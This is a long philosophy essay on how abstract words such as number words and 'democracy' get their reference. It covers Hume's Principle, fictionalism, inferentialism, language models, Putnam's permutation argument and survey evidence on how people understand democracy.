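Frege suggested that number words could get their reference if people settled when whole sentences about numbers are true, without first finding a number and then naming it. He considered the rule that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one (#F = #G ↔ F ≈ G). Philosophers call this rule Hume's Principle because Frege credited it to David Hume.

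Suppose each cup on a table sits on its own saucer, and no saucer is empty. A child who can't count can see that the cups and saucers pair off. By Hume's Principle, the number of cups is the number of saucers. This is an identity statement, like "Eric Blair is George Orwell", and it is true. Defenders of Frege's idea infer that "the number of cups" must refer to something. They also have an answer to Benacerraf, since the child needed contact only with the cups and saucers.

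Frege could then define the numbers one after another:

1. Zero is the number of things that are not identical to themselves. There are no such things.
2. One is the number of things identical to zero. Zero is the only such thing.
3. Two is the number of things identical to zero or one, and so on.

These numbers are all different, because a collection of one thing does not pair off with a collection of two. They also never run out, since each new number is one more thing to count. So there would be infinitely many numbers even if the world contained only a few pebbles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstractionism in Mathematics* sets out the full result, Frege's theorem. It states that all the Peano axioms follow from Hume's Principle, given suitable definitions and a logic that allows generalisations about properties as well as objects.

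Frege nevertheless rejected Hume's Principle as a definition of number because we can use it to decide whether the number of cups is the number of saucers, but not whether the number of cups is Julius Caesar. He noticed the same gap in a similar rule for directions, that two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel. That rule does not settle whether England is the direction of the Earth's axis. Nobody would confuse the two, Frege wrote, but "that is no thanks to our definition". He instead defined numbers as a kind of set, relying on a principle about sets from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in 1902.

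Studd (2022), in *The Caesar problem*, explains why the question matters for reference. These three claims cannot all be true:

- Hume's Principle gives "the number of cups" one definite referent.
- "Is the same as" works as usual, so "the number of cups is Caesar" is true or false.
- Hume's Principle leaves "the number of cups is Caesar" neither true nor false.

Hume's Principle is true on many interpretations of the number words. If it is true on one interpretation, it stays true when Caesar replaces the number three and nothing else changes, because the same collections still share a number. If the principle is all that fixes the reference of "three", it is hard to see why the word doesn't refer to Caesar.

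Hale and Wright (2001), in *To Bury Caesar*, try to show that Caesar is not a number without adding anything to Hume's Principle. They argue, roughly, that a rule for when numbers are the same already shows what sort of thing numbers are. Sameness of number depends on whether things can be paired off, whereas sameness of person depends on something like the continuity of a life. Studd thinks this expects far too much of Hume's Principle, and that people can just add a rule that Caesar is not a number. Fraser MacBride objects that if Caesar were in fact a number, the new rule would make a true sentence count as false. But if the rules give number words their reference, there was no earlier fact for the new rule to contradict.

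No theorem of arithmetic depends on an answer to the Caesar problem. Even if nobody has a good one, "three" has definite content for everything mathematicians do with it, and would be indeterminate only in philosophical questions, such as whether three is Julius Caesar.

### From two cups to a number

Thomasson (2020), in *Easy Ontology*, thinks people can show that numbers exist without Frege's apparatus:

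1. There are two cups on the table.
2. If there are two cups on the table, the number of cups on the table is two.
3. So the number of cups on the table is two.
4. So there is a number.

On Thomasson's view, anyone who has mastered the word "number" is entitled to step 2 without further investigation, so people need only know the word and look at the table to know that there are numbers.

One worry is that this makes it too easy to prove that things exist. Stephen Schiffer invented the word "wishdate" for a person who comes into existence whenever someone wishes for a date. If the definition alone entitled people to say that everyone who wishes for a date gets a wishdate, wishing would be enough to create a person. Schiffer's answer is that a new word must not change what we already believe about causes and effects, a test that "number" passes and "wishdate" fails. But passing this test is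 not enough, because Russell's paradox shows that a harmless-looking principle can contain a contradiction.

Hofweber (2022), in *Thomasson on Easy Arguments*, objects to step 4 on linguistic grounds. If somebody asks what you had for lunch, "I had two bagels" is a good answer, but "the number of bagels I had is two" is a strange one, because it suits the question of how many bagels you had. Hofweber compares the longer sentence to "Quietly Mary entered", in which "quietly" moves to the front for emphasis but still describes how Mary entered. He argues that "two" similarly moves away from "bagels" for emphasis but still functions as an adjective, so it does not name anything. Felka (2022) also defends a linguistic objection to these arguments.

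This explains the sentence about bagels well, but it is harder to apply to "17 is prime", where "17" has no noun it could have moved away from. Hofweber also asks why, if competence settles whether there are numbers, competent speakers still argue about that but not about how many sides a triangle has. Thomasson can reply that being entitled to a conclusion does not force anyone to accept it, but this does not explain the difference between numbers and triangles.

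### Fictionalism

Hartry Field agrees with platonists that "3 is prime" purports to describe an abstract object, but denies that any such objects exist. On his view, called fictionalism, "3 is prime" is untrue for the same reason as "the tooth fairy is generous". The usual objection, due to W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, is that physics uses mathematics throughout, and we have good reason to think that physics is true.

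Field's reply is that mathematics can be useful without being true, provided that it is conservative. Roughly, this means that adding mathematics to a set of claims about physical things never yields a conclusion about physical things that did not already follow from those claims. If there are three red cups, two blue cups and no others on a table, arithmetic quickly shows that there are five cups. Logic alone leads to the same conclusion by a longer route (there is a cup, and another cup, and so on up to five, and no more). *Nominalism and the Contingency of Abstract Objects* (1992) describes Field as holding that endorsing a mathematical theory commits a person only to its conservativeness.

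This answers Quine and Putnam only if physicists can state their theories without numbers. Field showed how to do this for Newton's theory of gravity. David Malament argued that the method would not work for quantum mechanics, and philosophers still disagree about whether it can.

Other fictionalists think Field took on more work than he needed to. They say that the physical world could be just as physics describes it even if there were no numbers, and that numbers only help us describe it. Alan Baker and Mark Colyvan reply that mathematics sometimes explains physical facts. Some cicadas spend 13 or 17 years underground, and biologists explain this by saying that prime cycles minimise overlap with other periodic species. A 12-year cicada could meet a species with a three-year cycle every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada would meet it only once in 39 years. The example is less damaging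 than it seems, since a fictionalist can say that 13 years do not divide into equal blocks of several years, which is a claim about years, not numbers.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* notes that fictionalists still have to explain why mathematics is worth doing if it isn't true. If fictionalists are right, "four" refers to nothing, but "mathematics" as the name of a discipline still refers to something, because there are mathematicians whether or not there are numbers.

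### "Democracy" as the name of a property

Thomasson also argues that if a barn is red, it has the property of redness, so that property exists. Norway is a democracy, so by the same reasoning it has the property of being a democracy. That property therefore exists, and "democracy" could be its name.

The argument does not show that this property is an abstract object. Thomasson says so in a reply to Otávio Bueno and Javier Cumpa, and leaves open the dispute between platonists and trope theorists. Trope theorists think that each thing has its own instance of a property, so on their view Norway's democracy is in Norway, just as the barn's redness is on the barn. A realist about social kinds could accept the whole argument.

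People also have less reason to believe in abstract objects for words like "democracy" and "love" than for arithmetic. They can say that Norway is a democracy without mentioning a property, so a sceptic about properties does not need anything like Field's laborious rewriting of Newton's physics. And much of what people say about democracy or love, such as "Democracy began in Athens" or "Love makes people careless", does not fit an object outside time. A platonist has to say that Athens was the first place to have the property, and that being in love, not the property of love, makes people careless. These paraphrases work, but they turn the sentences into claims about cities and lovers. "17 is prime" is harder to paraphrase in this way.

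Benacerraf's problem is milder for "democracy" than for "four", because people can observe governments that have the property "democracy" refers to. But observing them does not settle which property that is. Norway has the property of holding elections, and also that of holding elections without jailing the leading opposition candidates. A state that holds elections but jails those candidates has only the first property. Both properties exist if Thomasson's steps are sound.

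Hume's Principle suggests a way to choose. Following Frege's rule for directions, we could say that two states have the same form of government exactly when they are governed in much the same way. But such a rule works only if the relation it uses is transitive. Hume's Principle meets this condition because if the cups pair off with the saucers and the saucers with the spoons, then the cups pair off with the spoons. Being governed in much the same way is not transitive. Imagine a row of states running from Norway to a one-party state, in which each government harasses its opponents slightly more than the one before. Each state is governed in much the same way as its neighbour, so the rule implies that Norway and the one-party state have the same form of government.

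If the rule requires states to be governed in exactly the same way, the problem disappears, but then almost every state has its own form of government. A more useful rule would need a criterion, such as whether the rulers can really lose office. But people would have to choose that criterion over looser ones, which the state that jails candidates also meets, and the existence of abstract objects gives them no reason to do so.

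## The case that use and inference fix what abstract words mean

Inferentialists think the criterion for applying the word "democracy" comes from how people use it. If speakers treat the jailing of opposition candidates as a reason to stop calling a state a democracy, then the word doesn't apply to such states, and we don't first have to find an object that it names.

### Writing down an inferential role

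Wilfrid Sellars proposed in 1953 that explanations of meaning should start with inference, and Robert Brandom developed the idea at length in 1994. Most philosophers of language start instead with reference and truth, and count an inference as good if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on recording what experts know, explains that on Sellars and Brandom's view, the meaning of a sentence lies in what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. The relevant inferences include steps of pure logic, such as the step from "A and B" to "A", but also steps such as the one from "it is raining" to "the streets are getting wet", which helps give "rain" its meaning.

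Part of the role of "X is a democracy" might look like this:

- It follows from "X's citizens can vote their rulers out at regular elections, and anybody may stand."
- "X's rulers can lose office" and "X's citizens may criticise the government" follow from it.
- It is incompatible with "One family decides who rules X."

The Peano axioms specify the role of "number" much more exactly:

1. Zero is a number.
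2. Every number has a successor, which is also a number.
3. Zero is not the successor of any number.
4. Different numbers have different successors.
5. If zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number has it.

The fifth axiom is the principle of induction. With s for "the successor of", it reads ∀X[(X0 ∧ ∀n(Xn → Xsn)) → ∀n Xn].

An inferential role consists of the inferences people ought to make, not just those they tend to make. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on chatbots and language, describes Brandom's picture of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. When someone asserts a sentence, others keep track of what the assertion commits the speaker to and whether the speaker is entitled to it. On this picture, when the official tells foreign journalists that his one-party state is a democracy, they can hold him to the conclusion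 that his rulers can lose office, even if he never draws it himself.

It is hard to say which inferences belong to a word's meaning. If all of them do, any two people who disagree about democracy mean different things by the word. If only some do, the theory needs a way to pick them out. Axioms specify the relevant inferences for "number", but people who argue about whether a state that jails candidates is a democracy are arguing partly about which inferences from "democracy" are good.

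### Roles inside a language model

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply a related theory, conceptual role semantics, to language models. On this theory, a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts in the same mind. They point out that "justice" and "wit" are meaningful without having a discernible referent, and that the meaning of even a concrete term like "postage stamp" does not depend on the things it refers to. If a country issued stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, people would still recognise them as stamps because they connect stamps with payment, letters and delivery. These connections also let people know, when credit cards appeared, that they could buy stamps with them.

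Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text arranged colour words internally much as people arrange the colours. They claim only that models capture some aspects of human meaning, and they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role.

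The example of justice does little to support the view that use and inference fix meaning, since a realist or a platonist would say that "justice" refers to a property. The stamp example shows that people do not learn the word "stamp" by collecting the things it refers to, but the word is still true of stamps.

Much of their evidence also concerns similarity rather than inference. "Democracy" and "dictatorship" appear in similar sentences, though no state can be both. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses doubt that the processing inside a model resembles what the theory describes.

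Brandom's version is more demanding. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), it requires speakers who can give reasons and whom others can hold responsible, so a model that imitates this practice does not take part in it. The paper disagrees with Gubelmann, who thinks that training on human feedback makes models subject to the norms of a language. Even if the paper is right, it may show only that a chatbot asserts nothing, and the chatbot's words could still have content.

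### Swapping the countries

Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations between concepts lets a person determine what a word refers to. The main objection is Hilary Putnam's permutation argument. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates the argument with two cats and an animal that is not a cat, but it works equally well with countries.

Suppose there are only three countries, Norway, Canada and North Korea, and the first two are democracies. Now reinterpret every word by moving each country one place along:

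| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Norway" | Norway | Canada |
| "Canada" | Canada | North Korea |
| "North Korea" | North Korea | Norway |
| "is a democracy" | true of Norway and Canada | true of Canada and North Korea |

"Norway is a democracy" is true on the usual interpretation. On the swapped one, "Norway" refers to Canada and "is a democracy" is true of Canada, so the sentence is still true. "North Korea is a democracy" is false on the usual interpretation and stays false on the swapped one, where "North Korea" refers to Norway and "is a democracy" is not true of Norway. Relations can be reinterpreted in the same way. If "trades with" was true of Norway and Canada, it is now true of Canada and North Korea, so "Norway trades with Canada" is still true.

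The swap preserves good inferences too. On the swapped interpretation, "holds free elections" is also true of Canada and North Korea, so it is still true of everything that "is a democracy" covers. A list of every true sentence and every good inference in English would therefore not settle whether "democracy" covers Norway or North Korea. Adding new words would not help, because the swap applies to them as well.

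### What might rule out the swap

Putnam used the argument against a certain kind of realism and did not believe that words might refer in this way. An obvious reply is that causes rule out the swap. Reporters in Oslo watch officials counting votes and write "Norway", and North Korea plays no part in this. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. It consists of sentences, and the swap can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else.

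Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that a causal constraint requires the right interpretation to respect actual causes, rather than just make sentences about causes true. The constraint applies whether or not anybody has a theory about those causes. This seems right, just as a rope tied to a boat and a quay holds the boat whether or not anybody has described the rope correctly.

Lewis relied on his proposal that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates. That would rule out a group consisting of Canada and North Korea as what "democracy" refers to. But it may not settle whether the word refers to all states that hold elections or only to those that do so without jailing candidates, since the members of each group have much in common.

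Inferentialists can also reply by extending inferential role beyond words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that even inferentialism needs links from perception to words and from words to action. An election observer who sees soldiers stuffing ballot boxes concludes that the vote was a sham, and a government that reads the observer's report may impose sanctions. These steps connect words to particular places, so the swap now changes something. But the role then includes causal contact with the world, which a model trained only on text has at best indirectly, through the people who wrote the text.

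Lewis distinguished this radical indeterminacy from a moderate kind, in which the rival interpretations have much in common. His example, from Hartry Field, is "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Einstein's physics has two quantities that fit their use about equally well, and the word seems to have referred to neither one in particular. "Democracy" could easily be moderately indeterminate. Causes and common features rule out North Korea, but they may not settle whether the state that jails candidates is a democracy.

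Field also asks what makes "entropy" refer to entropy and "insanity" to insanity. He argues that if words refer to definite things, some natural facts must make them do so, and that if there are no such facts, definite reference is an illusion. Disquotationalists reply that "'entropy' refers to entropy" is trivial and needs no further explanation. That may satisfy people asking about their own words, but it is less helpful with a language model, because they would first have to know that the model's word "entropy" translates into theirs.

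### Why numbers are different

No cause connects "27" with the number 27 (this is Benacerraf's problem again), so nothing seems to stop "27" from referring to something else if the other number words shift with it. In their survey of the problem, *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh (2015) recall Benacerraf's 1965 point that mathematicians can build the numbers out of sets in different ways. Ernst Zermelo's two is {{∅}}, a set whose only member is the set containing the empty set, whereas John von Neumann's two is {∅, {∅}}. Arithmetic is the same for both versions because it depends only on how the numbers are ordered.

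Two collections that match one to one, with zero matched to zero and successors to successors, are isomorphic. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two collections that satisfy the Peano axioms are isomorphic. The idea is simple:

1. Match the zero of one collection with the zero of the other.
2. Whenever two things match, match their successors.
3. The things in the first collection that now have a partner include zero and the successor of anything else that has one. By induction, everything in the first collection has a partner.
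4. The same reasoning shows that nothing in the second collection is left over.

The axioms determine the structure of the numbers, including how many there are and their order, but not which objects the numbers are.

The proof needs induction to apply to every collection of numbers. That requires second-order logic, which allows generalisations about properties as well as objects. In first-order logic, induction covers only properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, so the axioms also have unintended models. Some start like the ordinary numbers but contain extra "numbers" that nobody could reach by counting from zero. Induction on the property of being reachable by counting would exclude these, but no first-order formula expresses that property. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, there are also models with as many "numbers" as a line has points.

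A sceptic can ask what entitles people to take "every collection" to mean all collections. Second-order logic also has weaker interpretations, on which the phrase covers only some collections, and on these the unintended models return. Logicians have tried to do without the phrase. One proposal, which Field defends, adds "there are finitely many" to first-order logic. He has suggested that the physical world could make "finitely many" definite, provided that time goes on for ever and no moment is infinitely far from another. Another proposal relies on Stanley Tennenbaum's 1959 theorem that if addition and multiplication must be operations a computer could carry out, all models of the first-order axioms have the same structure. This comes close to saying that use fixes the numbers, since people add by following a procedure. Button and Walsh object that "finite" and "computable" are themselves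 the sort of notion in dispute.

The sceptic's argument has a problem too, because it uses first-order logic to describe the unintended models, and a formula of first-order logic is a finite string of symbols. Someone with no definite idea of "finite" could not say what first-order logic is, and so could not use it to describe those models.

Charles Parsons uses a version of Dedekind's theorem that does not mention models. He imagines Kurt and Michael, who each have their own words for zero, successor and number. If each can use the other's words in his own inductions, both can prove that Kurt's numbers and Michael's match. Field doubts whether Kurt may assume that Michael accepts induction for Kurt's words. Button and Walsh conclude that the result can show that Kurt and Michael are doing the same arithmetic, but cannot explain what anybody's words refer to.

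Number words may require only that people do the same arithmetic with them. If "27" referred to one set when Kurt used it and to another when Michael did, they would still agree on every sum and on how many cups are on the table. But it matters a great deal which country "Norway" refers to, because people live there and others may send them aid or impose sanctions.

Better axioms alone would not make "democracy" definite. The Peano axioms describe a single structure, but "democracy" has to apply to many different states, much as "group" in algebra applies to many structures. "Group" is still definite because its axioms use only an operation, an identity element and inverses, and so settle every case. A definition of democracy would need words like "free", "fair" and "opponent", which have borderline cases of their own. Even a precise definition would not by itself rule out the swap.

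### Thinkers with no senses

The contrast suggests that a mind could have definite mathematical thoughts without any contact with the world. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, argues that this is possible. He imagines a pure thinker, which has never had any senses, not even a sense of its own body. It could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also have concepts such as "cause" and "object". It could not fully grasp "red" or "painful", and without some connection to Barack Obama it could think about him only as whoever fits a certain description.

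Chalmers argues that we can imagine a being that thinks without having senses, and that neither psychology nor philosophy has given a good reason to think it impossible. This is fairly weak support, since people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible. He concludes that a lack of senses is not enough to show that language models don't think, but he does not claim that they do.

A pure thinker that could also read and write would do better. Chalmers thinks it could learn to talk about Obama much as people learn to from newspapers, and could know many social and historical facts in structural terms. "Democracy" fits this fairly well, since much of the concept concerns who can remove whom from office. But structure alone allows the swap again, because almost any large enough collection of things can be arranged to have a given structure. Lewis notes that M. H. A. Newman anticipated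 Putnam's argument in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that words alone leave an ambiguity that no model can remove:

1. Imagine two communities in very different worlds, perhaps humans and intelligent ants, that share no concepts.
2. They could have the same number of concepts, and so the same number of words.
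3. Sounds and spellings are arbitrary, so they could use the same words.
4. The probability of each word in each context could also be the same, or nearly so.
5. A model trained on either community's text would then learn the same thing, and could not tell which community's concepts its words express.

Nissani concludes that a model's words have no connection to concepts, but step 4 needs more support than it gets. The probabilities of one community's text do not show that a community with completely different concepts could produce text with the same probabilities. If the ants' text matched human text about arithmetic, including the proofs, the ants would have something with the structure of the numbers, so their concepts would not be completely different from ours.

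The last step also goes from what a model can distinguish to what its words mean. If Putnam is right about Twin Earth, "water" referred to H₂O even when nobody could tell it from XYZ. The model's text came from one community and not the other, which may settle what its words refer to. Nissani's argument works only against the view that patterns among words alone fix what the words mean.

### Proofs that machines write

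AI systems now write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and these proofs are the strongest example of a machine using words with the right inferences. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, however long, only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

This largely answers the complaint that models capture only similarity. The agents also do more than repeat human arguments. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve, when no human had a proof it could copy. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that the refutation came with a Lean proof.

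A sceptic could say that such systems handle only formal symbols, not the English word "number". That objection would be hard to maintain against a system that can turn a mathematician's written proof into one that Lean accepts, because the system would have to connect English prose with formal definitions.

The proofs still leave room for doubt about content. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a model follows the rules for "and", which allow it to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and either one from "A and B". But they note that an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, fits the same pattern, and it might represent conjunction or might just be part of an electrical panel. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express something true or false, and they deny that a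 model's sentences do. The same gate also computes "or" if an engineer lets 0 stand for "true" and 1 for "false".

The comparison with a gate is less convincing for a system that handles thousands of connected definitions. A gate fits many interpretations because it does so little, but anything that fits a whole long proof in number theory must share much of the structure of the numbers. Complexity alone still can't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since a proof checker follows the rules flawlessly and few people would say that it has thoughts about primes. A proof also doesn't rule out unintended models, because whatever follows from the axioms is true in every model of them.

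That last limitation applies to human mathematicians too, because their proofs also hold in the unintended models. If people's number words are definite up to structure, something other than proof must make them so, such as an understanding of "every collection" or the way people count. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that human speakers have beliefs about what their words mean and intend to express particular thoughts with them. If they are right, a language model lacks these beliefs and intentions, and no proof, however difficult, could supply them.

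## How far people share the concepts behind abstract words

If speakers' beliefs and intentions give words their content, people with different beliefs about democracy may mean different things by "democracy". Baggio and Murphy's view that each person has their own concept has the same consequence. Psychologists have measured how much people's concepts differ, though mostly for words such as "finch" rather than "democracy".

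### Finches, seals and cigarettes

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each person one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. People assigned "finch" answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person judged 36 pairs twice, and the two answers matched 88 percent of the time.

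The researchers then used a statistical model to group people who answered alike, and took each group to have its own variant of the concept. The model used few groups unless adding more predicted the answers much better. It also accounted for how often people contradicted themselves, so careless answers should not have produced extra groups. With about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 variants for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a variant was 14 to 70 percent for the animals and 13 to 33 percent for the politicians.

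Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They usually guessed about two thirds, even on questions where almost nobody agreed with them.

A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers of variants. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided over whether seals are graceful.

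These variants are probably not different concepts in the sense that matters for reference. People who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would still point to the same birds. Frege made a similar point in 1892 about "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse. A painter, a rider and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with the name, but all three can use it in the same sense. The politicians are an even clearer case, since people who disagree about whether Joe Biden is more like Bernie Sanders or George W. Bush have different opinions about the same man. The study does show that people connect different information with the same word and don't realise how much others differ.

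Part of the difference may come from general habits of comparison. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, found that some people group animals by biological kind, while others give more weight to things like habitat. In a sample of 80, people who grouped animals by kind also tended to say that a train is more like a motorcycle than like a platform, although the correlation was only 0.33. Duan and Lupyan then asked 48 people to write three clues for each of 20 words, and 154 others to guess the words. Guessers did somewhat better when their habits of comparison resembled the clue-writer's. The effect barely reached statistical significance, and unlike people in conversation, the players couldn't ask each other questions.

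Duan and Lupyan also describe an older study that bears more directly on reference. A US government survey asks, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" When researchers asked people what they had counted, about half had included only puffs they inhaled, and the other half every puff. Some 23 percent counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54 percent counted a cigarette after a single puff. Because people differed in what they took the words to cover, two people with the same history could sincerely give opposite answers. The difference affects only some respondents, since someone who smoked a pack a day for twenty years would answer yes on any of these interpretations.

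### Do people differ more over abstract words?

An idea of justice is harder to check than an idea of a dog, which anyone can compare with actual dogs, so we might expect people to differ more over abstract words. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, tested this with 20 adults and 90 words. According to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*, the words were Chinese nouns, ranging from names of physical objects to words such as "relationship" and "effect". The more abstract the words were, the more people differed, both in how they rated the relations among the words and in their brain activity in response to each word.

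Studies of text give similar results. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages. Languages can still have much in common. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) placed about 1,000 concepts from 53 languages on 13 dimensions, including colour, taste, number, emotion and social life. Languages resembled one another more on these dimensions than on the other measures the researchers tried, and climate explained some of the remaining differences.

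The brain evidence is now in dispute. In October 2026, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues reported the opposite of Wang and Bi's result in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*. They scanned three groups of 44, 44 and 23 people who were rating how familiar they found a total of 806 nouns. Brain activity was more alike across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. In the default mode network, a set of brain regions that many researchers link to processing meaning, the correlation between a word's concreteness and the similarity of brain activity across people was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the three groups. The result held after the researchers controlled for the words' frequency, length and the age at which people learn them.

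Wang and Bi's result might have another explanation. In *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, Botch and Finn (2024) scanned the brains of 45 people while each listened to four stories. Each person's brain response to how concrete the words were stayed much the same from story to story and was distinctive enough to help identify that person. The response to abstractness varied between stories even within one person. So two people's responses to abstract words may differ because each person's response changes from one occasion to the next, without either person having a stable concept of their own.

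Mazurchuk and colleagues studied many more words and participants than Wang and Bi, so their brain results deserve more weight. But those results do not contradict Wang and Bi's ratings or the studies of text, and similar brain activity is weak evidence of similar content. Two people could use the same social and emotional regions to think about democracy and still disagree about which countries are democracies.

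### What people say democracy is

Surveys that ask directly about "democracy" appear to show deep disagreement. The largest recent one is the Democracy Perception Index, an annual poll whose latest edition covered more than 94,000 people in 98 countries in March and April 2026, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026). Nira Data's *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (2025) gives the previous year's figures and the wording of the question, which was about the "most important purpose of democracy". The table shows the percentage of countries in which each answer was the most common.

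| Most common answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving living standards and well-being | 52 | 62 |
| Promoting a fair and peaceful society | 13 | 18 |
| Being able to freely choose the government | 19 | 10 |
| Protecting individual rights and freedoms | 16 | 9 |

We can learn little from these figures about what the word means, because a thing's purpose is not its definition. A hospital's purpose is to make people better, but a hospital that fails to do so is still a hospital. The changes between the two years may also exaggerate any change in opinion, because the table counts only the top answer in each country. Where two answers are close, a small shift can move the whole country from one row to another.

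Chu, Williamson and Yeung, in *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, used a better method. In 2023 they showed 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States descriptions of two invented countries and asked which was more democratic. They varied nine features of the countries at random, which allowed them to work out how much each feature affected people's choices. These are the average effects, in percentage points, on the chance that people chose a country:

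- free and fair elections, compared with no elections: 17
- strong protection of civil liberties, compared with none: 16
- equal rights for men and women, compared with very unequal rights: 14
- relative equality between rich and poor, compared with high inequality: 10
- a leader who frequently follows the majority's preferences: about 10

Whether citizens obeyed the government made little difference to how democratic people judged a country to be, even though some authoritarian governments present obedience as democratic. Elections and civil liberties were among the three most important features in all six countries. When people were asked in 2025 what democracy is for, the most common answer in Egypt, Japan and Thailand was living standards. So people may well think that democracy is for making life better and still recognise it by its elections.

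The experiment measured averages, which could hide differences between individuals. If half the people in every country looked mainly at elections and the other half mainly at equality, the averages would still be similar across countries. Participants judged which of two countries was more democratic, not whether either was a democracy, so the results do not show how bad an election has to be before people stop calling a country a democracy.

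Other surveys suggest that some people have an unusual concept of democracy, or hardly any. *Under the Veil of Democracy* (Chapman, Hanson and colleagues) discusses people who associate democracy with military or religious rule, and cites a national survey in Russia in which 31 percent were unsure what democracy meant. In El Salvador, according to Americas Quarterly (2026), a majority think the country's last authoritarian regime respected civil liberties more than the current government does. Yet support for democracy there rose by seven points between 2023 and 2026, and 83 percent approve of the president. Americas Quarterly concludes that for Salvadorans, winning elections and delivering results are enough to make a government democratic. Many of them may instead know their president is weakening democracy and think the fall in crime is worth it.

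### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people who understand them well can still dispute their proper use endlessly. He considered democracy a prime example. In his account, people use such a concept to praise something with several parts, but they rank the parts differently. One person cares most about citizens' power to remove a government, another about equal access to office, and a third about constant participation in politics. Each side knows that others reject its ranking and defends it against theirs.

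Gallie also required that all sides trace their use to a common exemplar whose authority they accept. Otherwise they might be using one word for different things, as people do with "bank". For democracy, his exemplar was a long tradition of demands and revolts against inequality. This is much vaguer than the standard metre bar in Paris, and people disagree about which revolts belong to it.

Gallie's account explains why arguments about democracy persist, but it doesn't establish whether anyone is right. If one ranking of the parts is correct, "democracy" could have definite content that many people get wrong. If no ranking is correct, the word has no definite application in cases where the rankings disagree, such as a government that voters can remove but in which few of them participate.

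### Should people give up the word?

Cappelen thinks there is a strong case for abandoning the words "democracy" and "democratic" in many contexts, a view he calls abolitionism. He wants to abandon the words, not the form of government. He argues that the words are defective and that people can easily do better. Instead of arguing about whether Hungary under Viktor Orbán was still a democracy, they could ask who was allowed to vote, who controlled the television stations and whether judges could overrule the government.

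*Conceptualizing and Measuring Support for Democracy* (2024) proposes 17 survey questions on the components of liberal democracy, because the word "democracy" varies in meaning across countries and probably prompts people to approve without thinking. This works well for a survey, but the list of components comes from an existing account of liberal democracy, so the choice of questions still depends on that concept.

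One reply from those who would keep the word "democracy" is that people can use it to argue about something important even when they define it differently. Peter Ludlow's example is a debate over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know all the facts about the horse but disagree about how to use "athlete", and so about what deserves the admiration that goes with the word. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell call such arguments metalinguistic negotiation. People who argue about whether a state is a democracy may be arguing about how a state must behave to deserve the approval that the word expresses. Cappelen could answer that they would argue better if they said openly that this was their subject.

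Another reply is that Cappelen's argument would also apply to "justice", "freedom" and "love". People disagree about these too, and few would want to stop using the words. Cappelen discusses this objection and admits that abandoning words can become a tempting habit. The strength of his case therefore depends on how bad "democracy" is compared with the alternatives. Chu and colleagues' results weaken his case, since people in six very different countries connect the word with the same two features, which makes it useful for at least rough communication.

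In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Suppose two people agree on every fact about the state that jails the leading opposition candidates, but only one of them calls it a democracy. If they also agree about whether its government is legitimate and whether other countries should impose sanctions, their dispute is only verbal. If they disagree about sanctions, their dispute is about more than the word.

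### Overlap, deference and the human standard

Internalists such as Baggio and Murphy answer that, despite this variation, people can communicate without sharing a language, as long as their individual languages overlap. In Chomsky's version, a listener starts by assuming that the speaker is just like them and then works out what to adjust, which is sometimes easy and sometimes hopeless. Marti and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in the first step, because people who overestimate how many others agree with them may not notice they need to adjust.

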